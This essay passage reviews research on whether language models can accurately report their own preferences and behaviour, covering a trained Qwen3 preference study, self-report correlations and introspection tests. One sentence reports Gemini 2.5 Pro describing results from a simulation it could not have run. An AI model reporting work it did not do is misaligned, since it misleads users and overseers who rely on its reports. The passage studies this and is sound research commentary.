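A stable tendency doesn't guarantee an accurate report either. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for invented characters. One character was choosing a washing machine, for instance, and cared to different degrees about features such as noise and price. The model saw only examples of choices, never the weights behind them. The researchers then asked it to state the weights and compared its answer with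 its own choices:

| | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. A smaller, 14-billion-parameter model learned to choose about as well but never learned to report its preferences accurately. Its reports were much better when the researchers trained only its first 10 to 20 layers. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

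Unstable behaviour explains only part of why models' self-reports fail to predict what they do. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the highest correlation any predictor could reach, given the random variation in each model's measured behaviour. The models' self-reports typically reached only 27% of that limit, even when the models had seen the exact questions.

Models' self-reports can also be unstable. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a study by Szeider in which they changed with how the context was framed, even though the task stayed the same. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they used to behave. Binder and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o. After they changed its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

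### Where Minsky's ordering holds

Minsky's ordering holds for referring to oneself and for having a description of oneself. Models do both very easily, but even the best still give conflicting answers to close variants of simple questions.

It is unclear whether language models are better at using a description to steer their reasoning than at staying consistent. Opus 4.1 apparently used its earlier internal activity to decide whether it had meant to write "bread". But the models tested with neurofeedback showed little control over their own internal activity, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from a simulation it could not have run.

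It is also unclear whether language models are better at describing themselves accurately than at staying consistent, and nothing so far suggests that they are. This matters for Minsky's argument because reflection is of little use if it relies on wrong descriptions. Models can describe themselves accurately in narrow cases, usually after special training or with carefully chosen settings.

Comparing test scores can't settle this question. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* averaged 86% when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly every time, while in a test of introspection, Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of injected concepts. But a model has a good chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, and almost no chance of guessing a random concept. Researchers also control how hard both tests are when they choose the exam questions and the layer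 where a concept is injected. The models differ too, since Opus 4.1 is more than a year older than the exam.

A fairer comparison would test one model on one set of questions. Researchers could ask the model to predict its answer to each question, then ask each question twice in separate conversations. If it gave the same answer both times to 90 of 100 questions but correctly predicted its answers to only 70, the two figures would be easier to compare because both are counts out of the same 100 questions. The result would still depend on the questions, because a model that can predict a one-word answer may be unable to predict anything about a story it would write.
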